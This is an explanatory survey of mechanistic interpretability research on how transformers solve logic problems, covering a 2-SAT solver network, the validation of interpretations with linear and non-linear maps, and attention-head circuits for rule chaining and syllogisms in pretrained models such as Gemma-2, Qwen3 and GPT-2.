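The written steps were less reliable than the final answers, so a correct answer does not guarantee a sound proof. In the worst case, a model trained on formulas that favoured some variables was 99.8% accurate on pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers, but only 86.1% of its written solutions were valid at every step.

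Pan and colleagues trained some models on formulas with 6–10 variables and others on formulas with 11–15. Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than a model had seen in training. Length may be part of the reason. A formula with ten variables takes up at most 176 tokens, while one with twenty takes up at least 328 before the model writes anything, so attention has to work over distances it never covered in training. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the reason, because the variable names were shuffled so that the models saw all 20 in training.

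Attention also becomes less precise as a problem grows. The softmax function gives every position some weight, so in a longer problem more wrong positions receive some. When Pan and colleagues made the heads in the hand-built network focus too weakly, accuracy fell, and it fell further on formulas with more variables. The same could happen in the trained networks, but Pan and colleagues checked only what those networks wrote, not how their attention heads behaved.

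Abbe and colleagues similarly concluded from other tasks that a network can do poorly on problems outside its training distribution even when training supervises every written step. Written steps let a network reuse a lookup, but the lookup may still depend on the length and layout of the training problems.

The four studies differ widely in how far they tested this:

| Study | Longer chains or larger problems | New symbols | New format or sampling method |
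|---|---|---|---|
| Maltoni and Ferrara | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Guo and colleagues (three-layer network) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues (three-layer network) | not tested | one per problem, over 82% | new pairs of familiar symbols, 100% |
| Pan and colleagues | sharp drop | not tested | new sampling methods, at least 99.1% |

The two networks with the clearest circuits have not been tested outside their training conditions, and the study that found the sharp drop has no circuit to explain it. Maltoni and Ferrara's network would be a good one for studying a circuit and its failures together. An experimenter could retrain it on problems with varying numbers of rules, test it on longer problems, and check whether layer 2 still attends to the right rule but too weakly, or attends to the wrong place.

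## Can a model decide logic problems without chaining rules, and how is such a claim checked?

A network can solve logic problems without chaining rules by trying every assignment of truth values. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, concluded that a small transformer had learned to do this. In the later version, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo and colleagues tried their conditions for matching a network to an algorithm on both this network and a well-known earlier interpretability study.

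### From clauses to implications

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two options, such as "A is true or B is false". The question is whether some assignment makes at least one option true in every clause. Here is an example with three clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

$$(A\lor B)\land(\lnot A\lor B)\land(\lnot B\lor C)$$

Each clause amounts to two implications, because if one option fails, the other has to hold:

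| Clause | Implications |
|---|---|
| A ∨ B | ¬A→B and ¬B→A |
| ¬A ∨ B | A→B and ¬B→¬A |
| ¬B ∨ C | B→C and ¬C→¬B |

As with Horn clauses, C follows from these clauses exactly when adding ¬C makes the formula unsatisfiable. In 2-SAT, ¬C becomes the clause ¬C ∨ ¬C.

A solver can settle this by chaining. Starting from ¬C, it gets ¬B, then A, then B, then C. This contradicts ¬C, so C follows.

A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some proposition's truth leads to its falsity and its falsity leads back to its truth. Such a loop rules out both values. If there is no such loop, a solver can build a satisfying assignment by repeatedly picking an undecided proposition, giving it a value that doesn't lead to its own opposite, and accepting everything that follows. This never produces a contradiction, because if x led to both y and ¬y, reversing the chain from x to ¬y would give y→¬x, and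 then x would lead to ¬x. With n propositions there are only 2n starting points to check, so the work stays manageable as formulas grow.

2-SAT and SimpleLogic overlap only partly. A rule with one premise is a two-option clause, but B∧C→D has three options (¬B, ¬C or D), which 2-SAT doesn't allow. SimpleLogic cannot express A ∨ B, and its problems never require the argument used to derive B here, that B holds whether A is true or false.

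### Trying every assignment

The other method ignores the implications and checks each assignment in turn:

| A | B | C | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | none |
| true | true | false | ¬B ∨ C |
| true | false | true | ¬A ∨ B |
| true | false | false | ¬A ∨ B |
| false | true | true | none |
| false | true | false | ¬B ∨ C |
| false | false | true | A ∨ B |
| false | false | false | A ∨ B |

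Two assignments satisfy the formula, and C is true in both. Adding ¬C ∨ ¬C rules out both, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable. Chaining gave the same answer, but in the table no row depends on any other.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, their network first parses the formula and then evaluates it under different assignments. The formulas had at most five propositions, so there were no more than 32 assignments to try.

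Parsing is necessary because the answer depends on which options share a clause. Consider these two formulas:

- (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B)
- (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B)

Both formulas contain A, ¬A, B and ¬B twice each. The upper one is unsatisfiable, while the lower one is true when A is true and B is false. A network that only counted symbols would give both the same answer.

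Once the clauses are available, a transformer needs surprisingly little machinery to evaluate them. What follows is one simple way to do it, not a description of the weights that training found. Let $c_v$ be the number of clauses that fail under assignment v. A single MLP neuron can compute

$$\text{ReLU}(1-c_v)$$

which is 1 if v satisfies the formula and 0 if any clause fails. The network then adds up these neurons, one for each assignment, and answers "satisfiable" if the total is at least 1. Attention can supply $c_v$ by averaging over the clauses, since ten times the average gives the count when there are ten clauses.

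The neurons work in parallel, so the method needs a wider network rather than the extra layers that chaining requires. It may also be easier to learn. A network with a neuron for only one assignment can recognise every formula that assignment satisfies, and each further neuron adds more formulas. Training can therefore improve the answers one neuron at a time, which is harder with forward chaining.

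### The cost of one more proposition

Every additional proposition doubles the number of truth assignments. Five propositions have 32, ten have 1,024, and twenty have about a million. Thirty propositions, the most that SimpleLogic allows, have about 1.07 billion, but chaining implications among them requires at most 60 searches.

For five propositions, the enumeration is exact. It declares a formula satisfiable only if it has found an assignment that works, and it misses none. But those guarantees belong to the 32 neurons and don't carry over to a sixth proposition F. Suppose the formula is

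$$(A\lor F)\land(A\lor\lnot F)\land(\lnot A\lor F)\land(\lnot A\lor\lnot F)$$

No truth assignment satisfies the formula. A network with neurons for only the first five propositions has never learned to count clauses containing F, so it would find no failures and answer "satisfiable".

More clauses could also cause errors, even with familiar propositions. In the simple design above, the neuron multiplies an average by ten. With 20 clauses, one failure would count as only half a failure, so the neuron would output 0.5 instead of 0. Two such neurons would add up to 1, enough for the network to wrongly answer "satisfiable". A network that chained implications could also fail on longer formulas, for instance because its attention became less precise, but it wouldn't need a new component for every new combination of truth values.

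Palumbo and colleagues didn't test their network on formulas with more than ten clauses or five propositions. Their evidence about its procedure covers only formulas within that range and gives no reason to expect the network to solve larger ones.

Even within the range, the enumeration has to cover every assignment. One table in the paper's appendix covers all 32, but another covers only 30. Leaving out two would make the procedure incomplete, since it would reject a satisfiable formula whose only solutions are among those two. Any assignment can be the only solution to some formula. For example, three clauses on A and B can force both to be true, and A→C, A→D and A→E then force C, D and E to be true. A random test might contain few such formulas, because many satisfiable formulas have several solutions and the network needs to find only one. Palumbo and colleagues also describe a completeness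 check with Z3, an automated solver, but don't give its result.

### Predicting the network and replacing its parts

Correct answers can't show which of the two methods the network uses. Palumbo and colleagues took their approach from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs. An analyst replaces a program's exact values with simpler descriptions and checks that calculating with the descriptions agrees with running the program. For example, the signs of two numbers are enough to determine whether their product is negative.

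Here the network's vectors are the exact values, and the algorithm's states are the descriptions. After parsing, the algorithm's state is a list of clauses. After evaluation, it is a record of which assignments work. This gives four tests for the 2-SAT network:

| | A single stage | Everything up to that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Start from the clauses read out of the network, and evaluate them by hand. The result should match the network's state after its own evaluation. | Start from the text of the formula, and run the algorithm. Its state should match the network's at the end of every stage. |
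| Replacement | Let the algorithm carry out one stage, write the result back as a vector, and let the network finish. The answer should stay the same. | Let the algorithm carry out all the stages so far, write the result back, and let the network finish. The answer should stay the same. |

To write the prediction for a single stage as an equation, let $n_i$ be stage i of the network and $a_i$ the matching stage of the algorithm. The map $\alpha_i$ translates the network's vectors after stage i into an algorithm state. For the network's vectors h before that stage, the condition is

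$$\alpha_i\big(n_i(h)\big)=a_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(h)\big)$$

Running the network and then translating its vectors into algorithm states should give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Replacement also requires a map from algorithm states back to vectors.

A prediction test isn't enough on its own, because the network may store the clauses without using them. A replacement test isn't enough either, because it can be passed by a false description. Suppose the parser is wrongly described as working out whether the formula is satisfiable. Writing that result into the network as a suitable vector could still produce all the right answers. A prediction test should show that the description is wrong, since the answer wouldn't be readable after the network's parsing stage.

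The cumulative tests matter more for replacement than for prediction. If each of three stages mismatches on at most 1% of formulas, the whole sequence of predictions can go wrong on at most 3%, because it goes wrong only when at least one stage mismatches. No such bound holds for replacement, because the rest of the network then receives a vector constructed by the experimenter, which may differ from anything the network produces in normal use. The only way to find out whether several replacements work together is to test them together.

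The error rates in the paper are upper bounds at 95% confidence, so a rate above zero doesn't mean that the researchers saw a mismatch. If N random tests all succeed, the largest error rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

A thousand successful tests give a bound of about 0.3% on the error rate. The bound covers only formulas drawn in the same way as the test formulas. A description that failed on every formula with a unique solution could still have a low error rate if such formulas were rare.

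If a network is built by hand, researchers can prove the match instead of estimating it. Pan and colleagues designed a transformer that writes out its search for a solution, and proved that it goes through the same states as DPLL, a standard search method, on every formula up to a given size, for some way of choosing which proposition to guess next. DPLL avoids listing every assignment by working out what each guess forces and backtracking when it meets a contradiction. When each clause has two options, working out what a guess forces is the same as chaining implications. But the proof applies to hand-chosen weights, and for trained weights a test on samples is usually the best available.

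### When the translation does the computing

All of these tests depend on the maps between vectors and algorithm states, so the proof by Sutter and colleagues that flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm applies to them. Linear maps may miss information, but flexible ones make a match uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations produces any given output. A flexible map can then recover the whole input from a layer's activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that make the network give the matching answer. The remaining assumptions are mild for a task like 2-SAT. The set of inputs must be countable, the network must have enough neurons to fit the algorithm's order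 of steps, and it must solve the task.

With unrestricted maps, one could appear to show that the 2-SAT network chains implications even if it doesn't, because the map would read the formula from the residual stream and do the chaining itself.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be found, using a three-layer network that takes four short vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They swapped parts of the translated activations between two inputs, translated them back, and trained the map to make the network's output match the algorithm's. With rotations as maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the two comparisons. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so that apparent finding disappeared. Even for networks with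 random weights, the match was above 80%.

The researchers measured these scores on examples they had not used to train the maps, so holding back test data doesn't solve the problem. Flexible maps did stay near 50% on one algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer. The theorem shows only that a map exists, so training can still fail to find one, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

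The study's results on language models show more clearly what linearity contributes. Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, had to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. It started to learn this only around training step 3,000. Flexible maps with eight layers gave a near-perfect match at every point in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

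### What linear maps can and can't rule out

Palumbo and colleagues restrict their maps to linear ones. For 2-SAT this is a substantial restriction, because no linear formula can work out satisfiability from a list of clauses. We can see why from four formulas:

| Formula | Clauses | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four combinations of A and B | no |
| 2 | all four combinations of C and D | no |
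| 3 | A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬B, C ∨ D, C ∨ ¬D | yes |
| 4 | ¬A ∨ B, ¬A ∨ ¬B, ¬C ∨ D, ¬C ∨ ¬D | yes |

Formulas 1 and 2 together contain the same eight clauses as formulas 3 and 4 together. Any weighted count of clauses therefore gives the two pairs the same total score, so no threshold can separate the two satisfiable formulas from the two unsatisfiable ones. If the parsing stage stores each clause in its own direction, a linear map can recover the clauses, but the network still has to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

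The definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, allowing only linear maps that never make a vector longer, so a map can't amplify a faint trace of information into a strong signal. Other researchers worry that allowing only linear maps already excludes too much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose internal codes are clearly non-linear, though it reports no known case of a pretrained language model in which a non-linear code plays a causal role. Because small networks can use non-linear codes, a poor linear match in a small logic network shouldn't count as proof that the algorithm is absent.

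A good linear match isn't proof either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions so that they look like one working mechanism. Its thought experiment takes a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" and adds a neuron that encodes whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output.

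Suppose this neuron has the value −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while another direction has −1 for singular and 1 for plural and controls the verb. A sentence about one man is then (−2, −1), and one about one woman is (2, −1). Suppose also that a map treats the sum of the two numbers as a single feature, which is −3 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. To raise the first sentence's sum to 1, the intervention adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1). The second number is now the value for plural, so the model writes "are". The model then seems to use gender to choose the verb's number, although the gender neuron has no effect on the output.

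Experiments on verb agreement and two-digit addition found such false features in pretrained models using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Similarly, in a 2-SAT network, one direction might happen to separate formulas that a certain assignment satisfies from those it doesn't, and another might push the output towards "satisfiable". A map that combined the two would suggest that the network had checked that assignment, even if it had actually chained implications.

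Switching off a component avoids this problem because it doesn't require a learned map. Removing the gender neuron, for example, would leave every verb unchanged. For the 2-SAT network, an experimenter could switch off the neurons that seem to check one assignment, then test the network on formulas that only this assignment satisfies and on formulas with several solutions. If the network tries assignments one by one, it should reject the first group and still accept the second. A network that chained implications would have no obvious reason to fail in this way.

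## Do pretrained language models solve such problems in the same way?

The circuits described in the previous sections came from networks trained only on logic problems. Pretrained language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, and they can solve simple rule problems after a few worked examples in the prompt. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues gave three of these models a shorter version of the task their three-layer network learned. They found heads that look up the relevant rule and then the relevant fact, and these stages were clearer than in the small network.

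### A shorter version of the task

The models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, where the last number is the size in billions of weights. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do.

Each chain has one rule instead of two:

- Rules: (A or B)→C, D→E
- Facts: A is true, B is false, D is true
- Query: C

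A correct proof states that A is true, then that A or B implies C, and concludes that C is true. Gemma-2-9B was given four solved examples before each problem and wrote correct proofs for about 83% of problems with "or". Mistral was given six and got about 70% right. Both did worse with "and", so Hong and colleagues analysed them only on "or". Gemma-2-27B was tested on both operators and got 86% right.

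Mistral's errors were mostly in choosing which premise to use. It solved 96% of problems when the query was E, which has only one possible premise, but 70% when the query was C. When the models failed on "or", they always got the first token wrong, for instance by starting with B.

D is true in every test problem for these two models. If D were false, A would be the only true proposition in the example, and a model could pick it without using the query.

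### Four kinds of attention heads

To find the attention heads that matter, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the query was C or E. The correct first token was A for one prompt and D for the other. They ran the model on the prompt whose answer was A, replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from A towards D.

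They then swapped the head's query, key and value vectors separately. If swapping the query vector changes the answer, the head attends to different positions depending on the question. If only swapping the value vector changes the answer, the head attends to the same position each time and passes on whatever information is there.

The heads fall into four families, which act roughly in this order. The table gives one head from Gemma-2-9B for each, with its average share of attention, leaving out attention to the solved examples:

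| Family | Layer and head | Reads from | Attends to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-locating | 19, 11 | the query position | the conclusion of the queried rule | over 85% |
| rule-moving | 23, 6 | the end of the prompt | the query position | about 50% |
| fact-processing | 26, 12 | the end of the prompt | the sentence that states the right fact | about 60% |
| decision | 30, 9 | the end of the prompt | the correct first proposition | about 80% |

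In the example, the rule-locating head starts at C in the question, finds the earlier C in (A or B)→C, and stores information about that rule at the query position. The rule-moving head brings this information to the end of the prompt. The fact-processing head can then look for "A is true", and the decision head picks out A.

Hong and colleagues also swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. They then replaced the key vectors for the rule section in the original run with those from the reordered prompt, so that each rule appeared to be in the other's position. This affected the answer most at the rule-locating heads, as expected if those heads search the rules for the queried proposition.

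Gemma-2-9B and Mistral use some of these heads more than once. After writing "A is true", they have to write the rule, and the same rule-locating and decision heads help them find it. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network also reuses its lookup at every step it writes.

### How much do thirteen heads explain?

The four families in Gemma-2-9B contain 13 heads in total. To test whether these are sufficient, Hong and colleagues let them run normally on a problem and fixed the output of every other head to what it would have been for the other query. They then compared the gap between the scores of the two possible first tokens with its normal size:

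| Heads running normally | Gap relative to normal |
|---|---|
| none | −1.00 |
| all 13 | 0.94 |
| all but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| all but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| all but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| all but the decision heads | −1.11 |

With all 13 heads, the gap reaches 94% of its normal size. The same test on Mistral's circuit gave 98%.

The fact-processing heads matter less in this test than the other three families. Without them, the gap is 17% of normal. The scale runs from −1, where the model fully prefers the answer to the other question, to 1, which is normal, so 0.17 is nearly three fifths of the way up.

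This is probably because the test compares A with D. To choose between them, the model has to identify which rule the query is about, but it doesn't have to determine whether A or B is true. In a separate experiment that swapped the truth values of A and B, some of the fact-processing heads had strong effects, but so did two heads outside the circuit. The 13 heads are therefore nearly sufficient for choosing the right rule, but there is weaker evidence that they are sufficient for choosing the right premise.

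The sufficiency test also didn't hold the MLPs' outputs fixed. Replacing the output of a single MLP had little effect except in the first layer, but testing them one at a time doesn't measure their combined contribution.

### Does a larger model work differently?

Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of attention heads, plus some heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the queried rule. Replacing the output of two of these additional heads with their output when the rule has the other operator pushed the model towards the wrong premise. Some of Gemma's fact-processing heads influence the output directly rather than through the decision heads, so its circuit is less strictly sequential.

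Hong and colleagues present these as differences between the 9B and 27B models. However, the 27B model had to handle both operators, while the 9B model was given only "or" and so did not need to read the operator. Testing both models on the same version of the task would show whether the additional heads come from the model's size. The researchers also analyzed the 27B model less thoroughly because their computing resources were limited.

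### Comparing Gemma with the three-layer network

Hong and colleagues describe the pretrained models as modular, but say the small network mixes its steps. The small network's first two layers already narrow down the candidates by truth value, and a signal at the query position determines where the third layer attends. In Gemma-2-9B, finding the right fact depends on heads that have already located the rule.

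The two models differ in many other ways:

| | Three-layer network | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 million problems of this type | ordinary text |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | four |
| MLPs | none | in every layer |
| Rules per chain | two | one |
| Operators | "and" and "or" | "or" |
| Correct proofs | 100% | about 83% |

The number of layers could explain part of the contrast. Four steps that each depend on the previous one need at least four layers, and the small network has only three. Testing whether pretraining produces the separate stages would require training a deeper network on the same logic problems and checking whether the stages also appear there.

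Hong and colleagues also call the pretrained models "lazy", because the circuit becomes active mainly after the query appears. Their search for the circuit was bound to favour this result, because it swapped activations between two prompts that are identical up to the query. With causal attention, the activations before the query are identical too, so swapping them can't change anything, even if the model has already done useful work on the rules. Gemma may extract some structure from the rules before it reaches the query, as the small network does, and probing its activations in the rule section could test this.

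The evidence that the models find the rule differently is better. Gemma's rule-locating heads match the queried proposition with a conclusion, whereas the small network apparently never learned such a match for the operator chain.

The small network shows one way a transformer can learn to solve these problems, but we can't infer from it how a particular large model solves them. We also can't tell from the comparison which of the differences in the table leads to a different circuit.

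### Boolean expressions and written proofs

Chen and colleagues looked for a pattern that several models share. The revised version of their study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3. The models evaluate Boolean expressions rather than chain rules. For example, a model is given truth values for A and B, is told that C is "not A or not B", and has to find the value of C. The model must answer "true" or "false" immediately. About half of the problems need an intermediate result.

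The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt. The query's late effect is unsurprising because the model produces its answer at the end of the query.

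They also found that the truth values in the facts still influence the answer in late layers, and more so for harder problems. That fits with the fact-processing heads in Gemma, which read the facts after other heads have found the rule.

To find out which heads do this work, Chen and colleagues sorted the most important heads into three roles: marking boundaries between parts of the prompt, moving information within a part, and retrieving truth values. Their formula assigns every selected head to one of these roles, so it isn't surprising that all four models have heads in all three.

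Switching the heads off is a better test, and the results differed between models. Removing the top heads from all three roles lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.6% to as low as 52.2%, while removing other heads at random had little effect. In Mistral, removing random heads also lowered accuracy substantially. Llama started at only 60.2% on one version of the prompts and fell to about 55% whichever role the researchers removed. The causal evidence for the three roles therefore comes mainly from Qwen3.

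The analysis also leaves out failures, because Chen and colleagues used only pairs of problems with opposite answers where the model got both right. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got both right in about 75% of pairs, Llama in 38% and Mistral in 35%. Flipping a coin for each problem would get both right in 25% of pairs, so many of the pairs used for Llama and Mistral may include lucky guesses.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two sizes of Qwen3 solve longer problems, with 8 to 18 rules and facts, by writing out each step. The models were least certain when they had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another premise, or choose a rule.

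Nguyen and colleagues used patching to trace these choices to about 3% of the attention heads. The heads that read facts and rules tend to be in earlier layers than those that make the choices, much as in Gemma. Disabling the selected heads lowered accuracy sharply on two collections of rule-chaining problems, but only slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The heads therefore matter for deduction, but the MMLU result doesn't rule out that they are general-purpose lookup heads, because MMLU questions depend more on stored knowledge than on finding statements in the prompt.

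### Finding the conclusion by elimination

A pretrained model can also reach the right conclusion without looking up rules one after another. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) tested whether GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, could complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it gives C a higher probability than B, which it did in 67% of cases.

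They found a circuit with four stages:

1. Some early heads favour B, because the first premise continues "All A are" with B.
2. Induction heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference. It resembles the guessing phase of Guo and colleagues' network, which also favoured conclusions that never appear as premises.

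Elimination works here because there is only one chain. If the prompt also contained "All D are E" and "All E are F", lowering the scores of B and E would leave both C and F. The syllogisms contained no such distractors, so they don't show whether GPT-2 could connect A to C.

Within this task, the evidence for the circuit is strong. Averaging the outputs of the circuit's heads damaged performance, but averaging the outputs of all the other heads preserved it. The circuit also passed both tests on three other forms of syllogism, the only others on which GPT-2 scored at least 60%. Llama 3.2 and larger Pythia models showed similar patterns, while Qwen 2.5 suppressed B at a different position.

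### When world knowledge gets in the way

With words in place of the letters, the circuit was still necessary for both plausible syllogisms, like one about mortal men, and implausible ones, like "All pilots are people. All people are blond". But it was no longer sufficient for the implausible ones. Other heads evidently contribute, and Kim and colleagues suspect that these heads carry knowledge from pretraining.

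They tested this by replacing the subject, such as "pilots", with another word, which shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond". With letters, changing the subject made no difference on average. With words, it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66, about three times the original preference. That ratio looks dramatic because the original preference was small, and the effect varied greatly between examples (standard deviation 1.27). Still, the contrast with letters supports the claim that the words themselves affect the answer.

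The logic networks trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols have learned no facts about the world that could conflict with a rule, so their circuits can't show how a pretrained model separates what the rules imply from what it learned in pretraining.

Stronger models seem to separate logic from intuition much better. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where logic and intuition agree and on ones where they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100.0% and 98.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger Llama 3.3 70B still scored 31.6 points lower on the conflicting ones.
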